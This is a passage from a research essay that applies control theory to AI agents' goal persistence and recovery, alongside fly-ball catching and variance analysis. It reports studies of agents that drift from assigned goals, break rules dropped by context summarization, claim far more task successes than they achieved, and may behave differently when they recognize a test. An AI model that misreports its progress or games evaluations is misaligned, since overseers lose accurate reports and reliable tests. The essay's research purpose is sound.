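The result in *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) is harder to dismiss. The models tested detected injections at moderate rates and never reported one that wasn't there. The researchers traced this behavior to two groups of features. One group responds to many kinds of perturbation and suppresses the other, which otherwise produces the answer "no". They didn't find this circuit in base models, which have been trained to predict text but not to act as assistants.

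A general tendency to say yes doesn't help a model when the question is where a concept was injected. *A mechanistic study of language model introspection* (2026) used a prompt with ten labeled tokens and injected a concept at one of them or at none. The model had to give the label of the affected token or answer "none". The text was identical in every paired run, so only the activations could reveal the right answer.

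Detecting an injection is also different from knowing what it contains. *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic* (2026), whose title states its conclusion, used 821 concepts and scored separately whether a model reported an injection and whether it named the right concept. A system that detects that something is wrong but not in which direction would have trouble correcting it. It could stop and start again, but it couldn't counteract the disturbance by the right amount.

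Detecting a disturbance would at most supply the perceptual signal of a control loop, as a thermometer measures a room's temperature without regulating it. To test for control, an experimenter could inject a concept before the model writes anything, keep the injection on, and compare answers from models that can and cannot detect it. If a model uses detection to oppose the injection, suppressing the features behind the detection should make its answers drift further toward the injected concept. If the answers stay the same, the model can report the disturbance but doesn't use that information to oppose it.

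## Recovery and goal persistence in language-model agents

A steered model that drifts off topic can correct only its own text, while an agent with tools can also correct things in the world, such as a program, an online order or a portfolio of shares. More kinds of events can also disturb the agent.

These events are either setbacks or interference. A setback undoes progress or blocks one way of reaching the goal, such as when a click has no effect, a tool returns an error, or someone deletes a file the agent has just written. Interference pushes the agent toward another goal, such as when a colleague's message urges it to do something else, or a large amount of unrelated material crowds out its instructions.

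In the loop equation, a setback is part of *d*, because it moves the controlled variable directly. Interference acts on the reference value *r*, if it acts at all. An email urging a fund manager to buy greener shares doesn't change the portfolio unless someone acts on it. The effect expected without control is therefore zero, so there is no missing effect to look for, and the stability factor would be zero or undefined whatever the agent did. An agent that ignores every message keeps its goal perfectly, but a thermostat also keeps its set point when someone talks to it. Resisting interference shows that a goal persists, while recovering from setbacks shows that the agent corrects departures from it, and an agent may do either without the other.

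### Setbacks on websites

In *StressWeb*, Bai, Wang and colleagues (2026) built 10 websites with 149 tasks, such as completing a purchase or scheduling an event. Eight models attempted every task on a clean site and under six altered conditions, while a script counted how many intermediate checkpoints they passed. Two of the altered conditions were setbacks, one in which clicks and text entries failed at random 35 percent of the time and one in which pop-up windows interrupted the work.

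| Condition | Checkpoints passed by models | Steps taken by models | Steps taken by people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 53.9% | 62 | 7.0 |
| Failing actions | 46.1% | 67 | 10.3 |
| Pop-ups | 43.0% | 73 | 9.7 |

People passed every checkpoint in all conditions, and Bai and colleagues conclude that the models lack robustness. But the models did fairly well compared with no correction. Suppose someone replayed a person's seven actions without correcting failures, and each action failed 35 percent of the time. All seven would work in 0.65⁷, or about 5 percent, of attempts. If each step had one checkpoint and a failure blocked everything after it, the replay would pass about 25 percent of the checkpoints on average. The models kept 86 percent of their clean score, so they probably repeated or replaced many of the failed actions.

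That baseline is rough because the models' long runs contain many redundant actions, so a replay of those runs would lose less to the failures. Replaying each model's own clean run with the same failures would be a better baseline. The numbers for people fit simple persistence, since someone who repeats each failed action until it works needs 7/0.65, or 10.8, steps on average.

The models scored worst when a button silently required a double click, passing only 26.2 percent of checkpoints. This changes how actions affect the website, so it tests whether an agent can learn a new rule more than whether it makes up lost progress. The models also claimed far more successes than they achieved, up to 5.3 times as many. An agent that wrongly perceives a task as finished has no error left to correct, so it stops, just as the thermostat beside the lamp stops heating a cold room. Stopping early is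 therefore weak evidence that an agent has dropped its goal. All eight models predate the leading models of December 2026, so the scores are out of date.

### Returning to an earlier state

In *Lost in Recovery*, Bang, Park and colleagues (2026) tested computer-use agents, which operate ordinary desktop programs through screenshots, mouse and keyboard. They used only successful runs whose recorded actions completed the task again on every replay. They replayed a run up to some step, had a separate policy take a few wrong actions, gave the agent up to ten steps to respond, and then replayed the rest of the recorded actions. They counted the agent as recovered if the screen matched the earlier one and the replay still completed the task.

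Agents rarely recovered in this sense. EvoCUA-32B, an open-weight model trained for computer use, recovered less than 1 percent of the time on average, and even Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4 had low rates. When Bang and colleagues showed the agents the earlier screen and told them to restore it, the rates rose by about 18 percentage points on average.

This criterion is too strict for testing whether an agent pursues its task. Suppose an agent has to make a title bold and save the document, and a wrong action opens a menu. If the agent closes the menu, makes the title bold and saves, it has completed the task. But when the experimenters replay the recorded actions from that point, the click on the bold button removes the bold, and they record a failure to recover. An agent that controls the outcome of its task would often fail this test, because it would keep working instead of stopping at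 the earlier state.

The low rates show that the agents weren't controlling the earlier state, but nobody had asked them to. The higher rates after an explicit instruction suggest that a prompt can turn an earlier state into a reference value. To test whether the agent controls the outcome, the experimenter would let it finish after the wrong actions and check the document. As a baseline, they would replay the remaining actions right after the error, since some errors do no harm.

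Agents also correct many of their own mistakes. *When to Intervene?* (Duan, Jia and colleagues, 2026) reports that agents made 1,403 errors in 1,259 recorded runs and corrected 725 of them without outside help. But an agent's own errors make poor test disturbances. An agent that accidentally clicks on the wrong field may well notice, while one that has misunderstood the task will see nothing wrong. A disturbance that the experimenter generates doesn't depend on the agent's state in this way.

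### When the record is wrong

A language-model agent often learns about a setback only from a message, and the message may be false. In *Cleaning an Agent's History Hurts When the World Still Holds the Error*, Pakhomov, Pang and colleagues (2026) varied the message and the world separately. They used AppWorld, a set of simulated everyday applications that share a database. They stopped an agent just after it had changed the database, and then either kept the change or removed it, and recorded it as either a success or a failure. GPT-5.5 or Claude Sonnet 5 took over from there. Over 1,040 continuations, they completed the whole task at these rates:

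| Actual state of the database | Record reports success | Record reports failure |
|---|---|---|
| Change missing | 28% | 45% |
| Change present | 49% | 38% |

A false message lowered success whether or not the change was in place. The experiment is close to the step in the test where a system is given a plausible but false reading. In tasks where the original change had added a row to the database, Claude Sonnet 5 added the row again in 4 percent of runs when the record correctly reported success, but in 51 percent when the record falsely reported failure and the model tried to correct an error that didn't exist.

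When the record showed success, the models repeated the request in 53 percent of runs if the change was missing and in 10 percent if it was present, so they must have had some way other than the message to detect the change. The wording of the messages may also explain part of the difference in their effects, because only the failure message was explicit that no data had changed.

In another experiment, Pakhomov and colleagues used a planning task in which an earlier agent had entered a wrong value. They left the value in place and measured recovery as the share of the next few wrong or empty entries that ended up correct. Recovery was 50 percent with the original record and 44 percent when they edited the record to show that the agent had entered the correct value. When they instead added a note that pointed out the mistake and gave the right value, recovery was 66 percent, compared with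 51 percent for an empty note of the same length. Without an agent, recovery would be zero because the entries would not change. But these rates combine correcting the old mistake with filling in empty entries, so they partly measure general ability.

### Pressure to change goals

Experiments on interference usually measure goal drift. In a *Technical Report* (2025), Arike, Donoway and colleagues put four models from 2024 in charge of a simulated share portfolio. The system prompt, the standing instructions at the start of an agent's context, gave each model the goal of either maximizing profits or minimizing carbon emissions. Shares that served one goal worked against the other. For 30 simulated quarters, each model received news articles and emails containing arguments for the opposite goal but no direct orders to adopt it.

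Each run under pressure had a partner run without it. The drift score was the share of the budget that the agent invested in line with its goal in the partner run, minus the share under pressure. If the share was 80 percent without pressure and 60 percent with it, the score was 0.2. With a plain statement of the goal, scores ranged from 0.51 to 0.93 when the goal was profit and from 0.25 to 0.37 when it was lower emissions. Telling the agent more emphatically that the assigned goal was its only one removed most of the drift.

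The partner run shows what the agent would have done without pressure, which is the right comparison for interference. But the score is biased slightly upward because Arike and colleagues counted a pair as 0 whenever the agent did better under pressure. If there were no drift and the differences between paired runs were normally distributed with a standard deviation of 0.1, the average score would still be about 0.04. A bias of that size matters for scores near zero, but not for a score of 0.5.

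Another version of the experiment included something like a setback. The agent was prompted to pursue profit until the fund met a certain target, and then to minimize emissions. When the goal changed, more than 95 percent of the portfolio was in shares that were wrong for the new goal, and the agent had ten quarters to correct this. Without an agent, the fund would have kept those shares.

Arike and colleagues scored new purchases separately from the failure to sell old shares, which they called drift through inaction. Drift through inaction was consistently larger than drift in purchases. After long profit phases, Claude 3.5 Haiku put nearly all its new money into the right shares but kept many of the wrong ones, although the prompt had told it to sell them. Haiku seems to have controlled its purchases much better than its portfolio's emissions. An experimenter who looked only at purchases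 would miss this and conclude that Haiku was pursuing its goal. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the best of the four models, never drifted in its purchases in 240 runs with a switch.

The goal switch also tests whether an agent is just repeating its earlier actions. Under steady pressure, an agent can keep to its goal by copying what it did in the first quarter, but after a switch it has to act differently.

To find out what causes drift, Arike and colleagues replaced the profit phase with one long message that repeated a single token. Most models drifted little. When they replaced the agent's past replies with random strings, drift scores rose with the number of replacements. The agent's past behavior in the context seems to matter more than how far back the instructions are. But this evidence is only suggestive, partly because an agent that copies nonsense gets the highest drift score without pursuing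 a rival goal.

### Drift inherited from another agent

A year later, *Inherited Goal Drift* (Menon, Saebo and colleagues, 2026) repeated the 30-quarter experiment with the profit goal. Under direct pressure, the newer models GPT-5-mini, GPT-5.1, Qwen3-235B, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.5 showed almost no drift, while the older GPT-4o-mini still drifted.

The newer models did worse when they took over from a GPT-4o-mini agent that had already drifted. Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Gemini 2.5 Flash continued its drift. Only GPT-5-mini and GPT-5.1 consistently returned to the assigned goal within ten quarters. When the inherited history included a goal switch after 32 quarters, only GPT-5.1 did so. Many of the others bought the right shares but didn't sell the wrong ones.

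Menon and colleagues scored the state of the portfolio at each step, so an agent could return to a score of zero. The takeover therefore tests recovery as well as persistence, but the new agent faced three influences at once: a portfolio of the wrong shares, a history full of wrong decisions and continuing pressure to make more of them. An experimenter could separate the first two by giving one copy of the agent the wrong portfolio with a clean history, and another the right portfolio with the history of wrong decisions. The pressure experiment used a single GPT-4o-mini run for all the takeovers, so some of the results may depend on that run. In a simulated emergency room, where agents had to rank insured patients ahead of uninsured ones, nearly all the models recovered after taking over under pressure.

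Imitation can work against correction by turning past errors into new ones. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) reports that models make more mistakes after seeing their own earlier mistakes, and that this happens in larger models too. According to *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability* (2026), letting the models reason before answering removes this effect. Reasoning also helped in the takeover experiments, but the reasoning versions of Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.5 still struggled to return to the right goal, even though they usually identified it.

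A simple model shows how imitation could produce such varied results. Suppose that at each step an agent corrects a fraction *c* of the present deviation, while imitation adds back a fraction *m*. After *n* steps, the share of the deviation that remains is

**(1 − c + m)ⁿ**

If c = 0.3 and there is no imitation (m = 0), 3 percent of the deviation remains after ten steps. With m = 0.2, 35 percent remains, and with m = 0.4 the deviation grows to 2.6 times its original size. A modest difference in imitation could therefore determine whether an agent recovers or drifts further.

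### The prompt as the place of the reference value

In all these experiments, the assigned goal is text in the prompt, so the system under test is the model together with its prompt. The experimenter can change the reference value by editing that text, much like changing the setting on a thermostat, without changing the weights (the network's parameters).

Deleting the text is one way to find out whether it sets the reference value. In *Governance Decay*, Chen (2026) gave agents rules such as never emailing anyone outside the company. As the context grew, the software around the model replaced the older parts of the conversation with a summary, and then a user asked for something that broke the rule. No model broke a rule while the full text was in its context. After summarization, agents never broke a rule that the summary had kept, but they broke 38 percent of those it had dropped. When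 Chen removed a rule by hand from a summary given to the model GLM-5.1, violations rose to 60 percent. They fell to zero when the rule was put back.

For company rules like these, the reference value seems to be in the text. Summarizing the text increased violations of these rules by 50 percentage points. It increased violations of general safety norms, such as not revealing a customer's social security number, by only 6 points. Training had presumably built most of those norms into the weights. Each trial ended with a single decision, so the experiment didn't test whether an agent would correct a violation.

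Another test is to change the prompt and see whether the behavior follows. After 15 quarters, Menon and colleagues replaced the profit goal in the system prompt with the emissions goal, without announcing the change. The GPT and Gemini models switched at once. Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 consistently kept pursuing profit, although the reasoning version of Claude usually switched. In the models that didn't switch, past decisions seem to have outweighed the prompt. These models may have missed the change, or they may have inferred the goal from their earlier decisions.

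Goals from training can also compete with the prompt. In *Asymmetric Goal Drift in Coding Agents Under Value Conflict*, Saebo, Gibson and colleagues (2026) gave coding agents 12 programming requests and a rule that favored one value over another, such as speed over security. In some runs, comments in the code supported the opposite value. When the rule favored speed and the comments favored security, GPT-5 mini was breaking the rule in every run by the ninth request. It drifted little when the rule favored security and the comments favored speed.

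Saebo and colleagues infer that the models hold some values more strongly than others. In control terms, the weights may supply a second reference value that conflicts with the one in the prompt. But the comments may have been more persuasive in one direction than the other. A warning about a security audit is a good reason to override a rule about speed, and it is hard to write an equally good reason for skipping a security check. An agent that obeys such a warning may also believe it is doing what its employer now wants.

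### A file that keeps changing

One experiment can combine a setback with interference. In this invented example, a coding agent has to add features to an online shop's program while keeping its 40 automatic tests passing. The agent works for 60 steps. At steps 10, 20, 30, 40 and 50, a script changes the same line in the file that calculates prices, which makes the shop round prices wrongly and six tests fail. The candidate variable is the number of failing tests, with a reference value of zero.

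For the baseline, the experimenter replays the agent's edits from an undisturbed run while the script makes its changes. Six checks then fail from step 10 to step 60. Counting each failing check once per step gives 6 × 50 = 300. If the agent takes four steps to repair each of the five changes, the count is 5 × 4 × 6 = 120, which is lower by a factor of 2.5. If the script made its changes only at steps 10, 30 and 50, the factor would be about 4. If the script changed the line every four steps, the factor would be close to 1, because the script would break the line again as soon as the agent repaired it.

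The surrounding software may retry failed commands or restore files by itself, so its automatic features should be the same in both runs. Such features can make a large difference. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* reports that changing only the software around Claude Opus 4.5 raised its score on SWE-bench Pro, a programming benchmark, from 45.9 to 55.4 percent.

Repairing the line fits at least three candidate variables, so the experimenter needs changes that affect them differently.

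| What the script does | Response if the agent controls failing checks | Response if it controls correct prices | Response if it controls the file's text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breaks the rounding | Repairs it | Repairs it | Restores the old line |
| Rewrites the line without changing any price | None | None | Restores the old line |
| Puts a wrong expected price into a check | Changes the program or the check | Corrects the check | None |
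| Breaks the rounding and deletes the six checks | None | Repairs it, if it notices | Restores the old line |

To test whether the prompt supplies the reference value, the experimenter can start a new run and tell the agent in its instructions that a colleague is looking after the checks. If the agent still repairs the line, it probably learned to do so in training.

By the third or fourth change, the agent's history contains several examples of repairing the same line, and the agent may be imitating them, so the script should break something different each time. The experimenter could also start some copies of the agent with a history in which it ignored failing checks. If those copies still make repairs, imitation can't be the reason.

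The experimenter can then add interference between two changes, such as a comment that prioritizes speed over working code, or 100,000 tokens of unrelated logs. The interference doesn't break any checks by itself, so its effect should appear in how the agent responds to the next change. If the agent still repairs that change in four steps, the goal has persisted. If it no longer repairs anything, the interference may have changed the goal, or the agent may have lost track of what it was doing.

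### When an agent gives up

An agent may stop repairing the program because it no longer has the goal or because it doesn't know how to fix it. In *Recover, Don't Just Continue*, Pan, Yao and colleagues (2026) gave small models feedback after failures in simulated household tasks. Repeating that an action had failed helped little. Three models had success rates of 20 to 22 percent, and explaining the cause of the failure raised these by 4 to 7 percentage points. The goal was the same in every case, so some of the failures came from poor diagnosis.

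An agent may also lack up-to-date information. In *When Harnesses Lose the Signal*, Xiao, Wang and colleagues (2026) showed a model outdated observations in text-based household tasks while leaving the simulated house unchanged. They then split the run into two copies at the same point and gave only one copy a fresh observation. They counted rescues, in which the fresh observation turned failure into success, separately from harms, in which it did the reverse. The separate counts matter because ten rescues and eight harms give the same average effect as two rescues and no harms.

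The same design can help find out why the coding agent stopped. The experimenter copies the agent at that point and gives each copy something different:

| What the copy receives | What was probably missing if this copy resumes |
|---|---|
| A fresh report on the checks | Accurate perception |
| An explanation of the fault | The ability to diagnose it |
| The original instruction again | An effective reference value |
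| An equally long but empty message | Only a prompt to continue |

The copy with the empty message is necessary because any message may restart an agent. In another AppWorld experiment by Pakhomov and colleagues, a neutral note raised Claude Sonnet 5's success by about 7 percentage points. If only the repeated instruction works, the agent could do the repair but was no longer acting on the goal. If nothing works, the experimenter should give the broken program to a new copy of the agent with no history. If the new copy also fails, the agent probably lacks the skill, and the original's failure is little evidence about its goal.

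### When a model recognizes a test

When a model's reasoning identifies a possible test, the model may do what the test seems to reward. Menon and colleagues found that some models' transcripts mentioned a possible evaluation. They suggest this as one possible reason why several models followed a user's message that contradicted the system prompt, since the test might have appeared to reward flexibility. If a test appeared to reward loyalty instead, a model could hold to its goal more firmly than in ordinary use, so the direction of the bias is hard to predict.

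Recognition is probably a bigger problem for interference than for setbacks. Few fund managers receive years of emails pressing the same point, but programmers often deal with failed commands and files that someone else has changed. A script that breaks the same line every ten steps would also look suspicious, so the experimenter should vary the timing and make the changes look like ordinary mistakes. If a change looks like a colleague's deliberate decision, a sensible agent might leave it alone.

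A model can recognize a test without mentioning it, so reading the transcripts isn't enough to tell whether it did. The experimenter can instead tell some copies of the agent that they are in a test and compare their repairs with those of the other copies. If the repairs differ, recognition affects the result, and the size of the difference is an estimate of how much. If they don't, either recognition has little effect or the uninformed copies had already recognized the test. Repeating the comparison with disturbances taken from records of real work would help separate these explanations.

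## Where candidate variables come from

An experimenter can apply the test for the controlled variable only to variables that somebody has proposed. The training setups for the warehouse robot and the maze mouse each suggested two obvious candidates, but an experimenter with an unfamiliar agent has no such list. A wrong candidate may also do well on the test, because many quantities vary together in ordinary conditions.

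### The fly-ball debate

Research on how outfielders catch fly balls shows how a list of candidates can grow. *No free lunch in ball catching* (Höfer, Raisch and colleagues, 2018) describes a debate of almost 50 years that began in 1968, when Seville Chapman proposed a rule based on the angle at which the fielder looks up at the ball.

Suppose a ball returns to eye level after *T* seconds and travels at horizontal speed *u*. At time *t* its height above eye level is (g/2)·t·(T − t), where *g* is the acceleration due to gravity. Its horizontal distance from a fielder standing at the landing point is u(T − t). The tangent of the viewing angle α is height divided by distance, so

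**tan α = g·t / (2u)**

The tangent therefore rises at a constant rate, but only for a fielder who is standing in the right place. For a ball that stays up for 4 seconds at a horizontal speed of 20 meters per second, with *g* rounded to 10, the values are:

| Where the ball will land | tan α after 1 s | After 2 s | After 3 s |
|---|---|---|---|
| At the fielder | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.75 |
| 10 m behind the fielder | 0.30 | 0.67 | 1.50 |
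| 10 m in front of the fielder | 0.21 | 0.40 | 0.50 |

If the ball's rise in the fielder's view speeds up, the fielder should run back, and if it slows down, the fielder should run in. In control terms, the candidate variable is the ball's optical acceleration, with a reference value of zero. Chapman wrongly thought that air resistance and spin hardly matter, according to *Paradoxical popups* (2008), but experiments supported the rule anyway. *Base on balls for the Chapman strategy* cites several experiments in which catchers adjusted their running speed to keep optical acceleration close to zero.

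The rule tolerates such errors because the distance to the ball always equals the ball's height above eye level divided by tan α. When the ball falls to eye level, that height is zero, so if tan α is still positive, the distance must be zero too. *The Generalized Optic Acceleration Cancellation Theory of Catching* (McLeod, Reed and Dienes, 2006) cites an earlier proof that any strategy works if it lets the viewing angle keep rising without reaching 90 degrees. Many different rules therefore lead to a catch, so a record of successful catches is weak evidence for any one of them.

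The next candidate came from a 1995 study in which McBeath, Shaffer and Kaiser had a fielder carry a video camera on the shoulder. They found that the ball's image moved along a nearly straight line. They called this path a linear optical trajectory and proposed that fielders run so as to keep it straight. Marken points out that the image in the same recordings also rose at a nearly constant rate. This rate, the optical velocity, became a third candidate. It differs from optical acceleration because zero acceleration allows any constant velocity, while a fielder who controls velocity aims for a particular one.

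Marken built a simulated fielder that controlled the vertical and sideways optical velocity of the ball. In the simulated fielder's view, the ball traced nearly straight lines, although nothing in the program controlled straightness. A version that controlled acceleration often ran too far or not far enough. In the equation, any constant positive rate of rise ends in a catch, so these misses presumably came from limits of the simulated loop, such as its delay and top speed. Marken took the misses as strong evidence that real fielders control velocity, but they show only that velocity was easier to control in that simulation.

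The straight-line candidate has more serious problems. When a ball comes directly at the fielder, its image moves straight up or down wherever the fielder runs, so the rule gives no guidance. It also implies that a fielder never lines up sideways with the ball before the catch. McLeod and colleagues analyzed 40 easy catches by each of five cricketers. Three lined up with the ball early and then matched its sideways speed. The other two got ahead of it and slowed down. These results count against the straight line and show that people doing the same task can control different variables. Two networks trained the same way from different random starting parameters might differ too, so the experimenter should test each separately.

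#### Disturbing the ball

For a while, both sides argued from the shape of the ball's path as the fielder saw it. One group plotted balls that flew over the fielder's head and found nearly straight lines. McLeod and colleagues replotted the same balls as tan α over time and found acceleration. Marken then reproduced both shapes with a simulated fielder that controlled the ball's vertical optical velocity and its sideways displacement from the line of gaze, rather than either of the plotted quantities. When he pushed the simulated ball from side to side in flight, the push correlated .98 with the sideways movement of the optical path but −.01 with the displacement from the line of gaze. He could tell from the near-zero correlation that the fielder was controlling this displacement, which he could not have told from the shapes alone.

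Experiments that disturb the target's path for real people have produced conflicting results. In one reported by Brown University (2010), 12 baseball and softball players wore headsets and chased virtual balls, some of which followed physically impossible paths. Their running fitted control of optical acceleration better than the straight line or a mental prediction of the landing point. But Shaffer, Marken and colleagues (2013), in *Chasin' choppers*, had people chase toy helicopters and ruled out optical acceleration. They found that optical velocity best matched where the pursuers ran, and a series of straight segments best matched what they saw.

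The two experiments compared different lists of candidate variables. The three theories in the Brown study did not include optical velocity. A fielder who holds optical velocity constant also keeps optical acceleration near zero, so the best of the three candidates can still be wrong.

Supporters can also protect a candidate from rejection by making it more flexible. *How Dogs Navigate to Catch Frisbees* describes two dogs with cameras on their heads. When a Frisbee turned sharply, the dogs seemed to abandon one straight line and start another. Marken replies that three straight segments would fit the curved path of his simulated fielder rather well, although the fielder wasn't controlling straightness. Hardly any disturbance can rule out a candidate that is allowed to start afresh whenever it fails.

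#### Prediction returns

*The predictive outfielder* (Aguado and López-Moliner, 2025) revived the idea that fielders predict where the ball will land. In its model, the fielder combines what is visible with knowledge of gravity and the ball's size, and keeps updating the prediction while running. This is still a control loop, but the controlled variable is the gap between the fielder and the predicted landing point. Under normal gravity, the model's paths are almost indistinguishable from those of a fielder who cancels optical acceleration.

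They therefore changed gravity by 10 percent in virtual reality and analyzed about 900 trials from each of 11 people. Under stronger gravity, people tended to move away from the ball, as if they expected it to stay up longer. If they had been canceling optical acceleration, they should have moved toward it. Adding adjustable parameters to the acceleration model didn't fix this mismatch. Hiding the ball for the last tenth of its flight may have encouraged prediction, but the differences in direction appeared while the ball was still visible.

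The study most relevant to trained agents is a simulation, *Catching heuristics are optimal control policies* (Belousov, Neumann and colleagues, 2016). The simulated catcher chose movements that minimized a combination of its final distance from the ball, its uncertainty about the ball's position and the effort of running. It wasn't given optical acceleration or any other catching rule. Yet on ordinary fly balls, tan α rose steadily, the direction to the ball stayed within about 5 degrees, and the catcher appeared to follow all four of the main rules in the literature. When the ball was too fast to catch while watching it, the catcher turned away and sprinted, and its movements no longer fit the rules.

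An experimenter who used only ordinary fly balls could have concluded that this catcher controls optical acceleration. A trained policy may likewise hold a quantity steady only because that helps it achieve something else.

### When a variable is only partly stabilized

A wrong candidate often gets a middling score instead of failing outright. Suppose one machine heats and cools two rooms. It adds the same amount *a* to both temperatures, *x* and *y*, which we measure from the desired temperature. The rooms have independent disturbances *d₁* and *d₂*, each with a variance of 1:

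x = d₁ + a

y = d₂ + a

The machine's sensor adds the two temperatures, and the machine holds the sum at zero. It therefore needs a = −(d₁ + d₂)/2, which gives

**x = (d₁ − d₂)/2 and y = (d₂ − d₁)/2**

Each room's variance falls from 1 to ½, so each has a stability factor of 2 under the do-nothing version. An experimenter who tested only the first room might report weak control of its temperature, but the machine doesn't control that temperature at all. It would let the room become very hot if the other room became equally cold. The difference x − y has a factor of 1, because adding the same heat to both rooms can't change it. The sum x + y has an infinite factor.

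Testing the second room helps show whether the machine controls only *x*. A machine that weakly controlled only *x* could also give *x* a factor of 2, but its heating and cooling would disturb the other room, and *y* would have a factor of about 0.9. If both *x* and *y* have a factor of 2, the experimenter should look for a variable that combines them.

### Searching for the best combination

Real control isn't perfect, so suppose the machine leaves a hundredth of the sum's variance. We can then score candidates of the form x + c·y for different weights *c*:

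| Weight *c* on the second room | Stability factor |
|---|---|
| 1 (the sum) | 100 |
| 0.8 | 45 |
| 0.5 | 9 |
| 0 (the first room alone) | 2 |
| −1 (the difference) | 1 |

The score rises as the candidate approaches the controlled variable, so an experimenter can improve a poor candidate step by step. With linear combinations, it is possible to calculate the best one directly. Let *B* be the covariance matrix of the recorded variables without control, which is a table of their variances and of how each pair varies together. Let *C* be the same table with the agent in control. For a list of weights *w*, the stability factor is

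**S = (wᵀBw) / (wᵀCw)**

At the maximum, a small change in any weight leaves *S* unchanged, which requires

**Bw = S·Cw**

This is a generalized eigenvalue problem, and standard software solves it. In the two-room example, *B* has 1 on its diagonal and 0 elsewhere, while *C* has 0.505 on its diagonal and −0.495 elsewhere. The solutions are equal weights, which give S = 100, and opposite weights, which give S = 1.

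For a network in a simulator, the experimenter can calculate *B* from the shifts in the open-loop runs and *C* from the shifts in the closed-loop runs. The average squares and products of the shifts take the place of variances and covariances.

The baseline matters because some combinations are steady for reasons unrelated to control. If the robot's log records its position in both meters and feet, one combination of the two never changes. A search for low variance in *C* alone would rank that combination first. Comparing *C* with *B* shows that the combination doesn't change without control either, so the experimenter can remove it before the search.

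The search can find a large factor by chance. Suppose an agent controls nothing, the baseline is known exactly, and the log contains 50 independent variables. With 200 runs, the lowest variance of any combination is roughly (1 − √(50/200))², or 0.25, according to random matrix theory, so the factor will be about 4. With 5,000 runs the factor falls to about 1.2, and with fewer runs than variables the search can always find an infinite factor. The experimenter should therefore choose the weights on one set of runs and calculate the factor on another.

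The search also gives misleading results when disturbances always push the same way. If the sun always warms both rooms equally, the machine keeps both temperatures near zero, and *x*, *y* and their sum all get the same high factor. Similarly, if an agent controls two variables equally well, mixtures of the two may score just as high, and the search can't show which pair the agent senses.

Many plausible candidates aren't linear combinations. For example, the tangent in Chapman's rule is height divided by distance. When the ball is 20 meters up and 40 meters away, one extra meter of height has the same effect on tan α as being 2 meters closer. At 10 meters up and 10 meters away, it has the same effect as being 1 meter closer. A search over the whole flight would have to use one set of weights, so it would do badly. Separate searches with small disturbances at several points would find weights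 that change from 2:1 to 1:1, and a person might recognize a ratio from this pattern.

### Uncontrolled manifold analysis

Motor researchers use a closely related method, which Scholz and Schöner developed to study how the body coordinates its joints. Many combinations of shoulder, elbow and wrist angles put the hand in the same place. The set of these combinations is called the uncontrolled manifold. If a person is controlling the position of the hand, the joint angles should vary mainly within this set. As *A multi-joint model of quiet, upright stance* describes, researchers compare the variance parallel to the manifold, which doesn't affect the hand's position, with the variance at right angles to it, which does. *Same geometry, different dynamics* calls this the dominant method in its family for inferring coordination from variability.

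In the two-room example, the manifold for the sum is the line along which one room warms as much as the other cools. The variance is 1 along the line and 0.01 across it, so the ratio is 100, the same as the stability factor.

This agreement depends on the disturbances being equally strong in every direction. Suppose the machine is off, and a wind cools one room whenever it warms the other. The sum will hardly vary, so the manifold analysis will give a high ratio even though nothing is controlling the sum. But the stability factor will be 1, because the sum varies just as little in the baseline.

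The ratio also depends on the units. *Coordinate Dependence of Variability Analysis* uses the method to illustrate the difficulties of analyzing variability through covariances. If we record the second room in Fahrenheit degrees, which makes its numbers 1.8 times as large, the ratio for the same controlled sum rises from 100 to about 139. The stability factor stays at 100 because changing the units affects both of the variances it compares.

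The analysis also doesn't find candidates by itself. *Affordances for throwing* explains that researchers must first choose both the variables that produce the action and the outcome that matters. The eigenvalue search requires them to choose only the variables, but it also needs a baseline. This is easy to get from a frozen policy but hard to get from a person.

### Candidates for a trained network

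An experimenter can start with the reward function, listing the quantities it uses and then calculating which other quantities rose and fell with the reward during training. For the warehouse robot, the candidates would include the distance to the lamp as well as the distance to the bay.

But a variable that the robot controls well may be missing from the list. By late in training, the robot may keep its battery so reliably charged that the charge never affects a delivery, so its correlation with the reward will be near zero. Logs from early training, when the robot still ran out of power, would be more useful. Even these logs omit any variable that nobody recorded. Much of a language model's behavior comes from learning to predict text, before it was rewarded for completing tasks, so those rewards are an incomplete guide.

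Candidates that don't depend on the developers' intentions can come from the network's activations. Probes are of limited use here because the experimenter has to name a quantity before training a probe to find it. The latents of a sparse autoencoder may include quantities that nobody thought to name, and the experimenter can treat each latent's activity as a candidate variable. During the open-loop run, the simulator ignores the network's actions, but the network must still receive observations. If a disturbance changes a latent's activity much less in the closed loop than in the open loop, the latent may measure something that the agent controls.

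An autoencoder trained only on ordinary runs could miss the latents for controlled variables, because it learns little about quantities that hardly vary, so the experimenter should also train it on disturbed runs. It will still miss a controlled variable that the network never represents as a separate signal. The network may also represent variables that the agent doesn't control, such as the position of every wall, which it uses to avoid collisions, so most latents will be poor candidates.

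The eigenvalue search requires no access to the network and no guess about its purpose. It will miss variables that the agent controls only occasionally, such as a battery charge that matters only below 20 percent, unless the experimenter searches those situations separately. It will also miss anything outside the log. If a lamp moves independently and the log omits its position, no combination of the other entries can express the robot's distance from it.

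A language model can read the simulator's code and a sample of runs, then write hundreds of candidates as short functions for a program to score. This is probably the quickest way to cover familiar ideas such as distances, ratios and orders, and it suits tasks whose variables have no units, such as whether a report is complete. But language models learn from human writing, and people are poor at guessing controlled variables. Viewers of the rubber-band game, for example, saw boxing kangaroos. The list is also unlikely to include variables that have no name, such as a particular mixture of brightness and texture. Telling the model what the agent is supposed to do will bias the list toward the intended goal, so the experimenter should get a second list from a model given only the logs.

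The methods work better together. If the search finds weights that change from 2:1 to 1:1 during a flight, a language model could suggest formulas that would produce this change, and the experimenter could test the formulas on new runs.

### Disturbances that separate rival candidates

Once there are several candidates, the most useful disturbance is one that affects them differently. Warming the first room by 1 degree and cooling the second by 1 degree leaves the sum unchanged. A machine that controls the sum will therefore do nothing, and the first room will stay 1 degree warmer, whereas a machine that controls only the first room will cool both. Warming both rooms by 1 degree is much less useful, because the machine will cancel the change whether it controls *x*, *y* or their sum.

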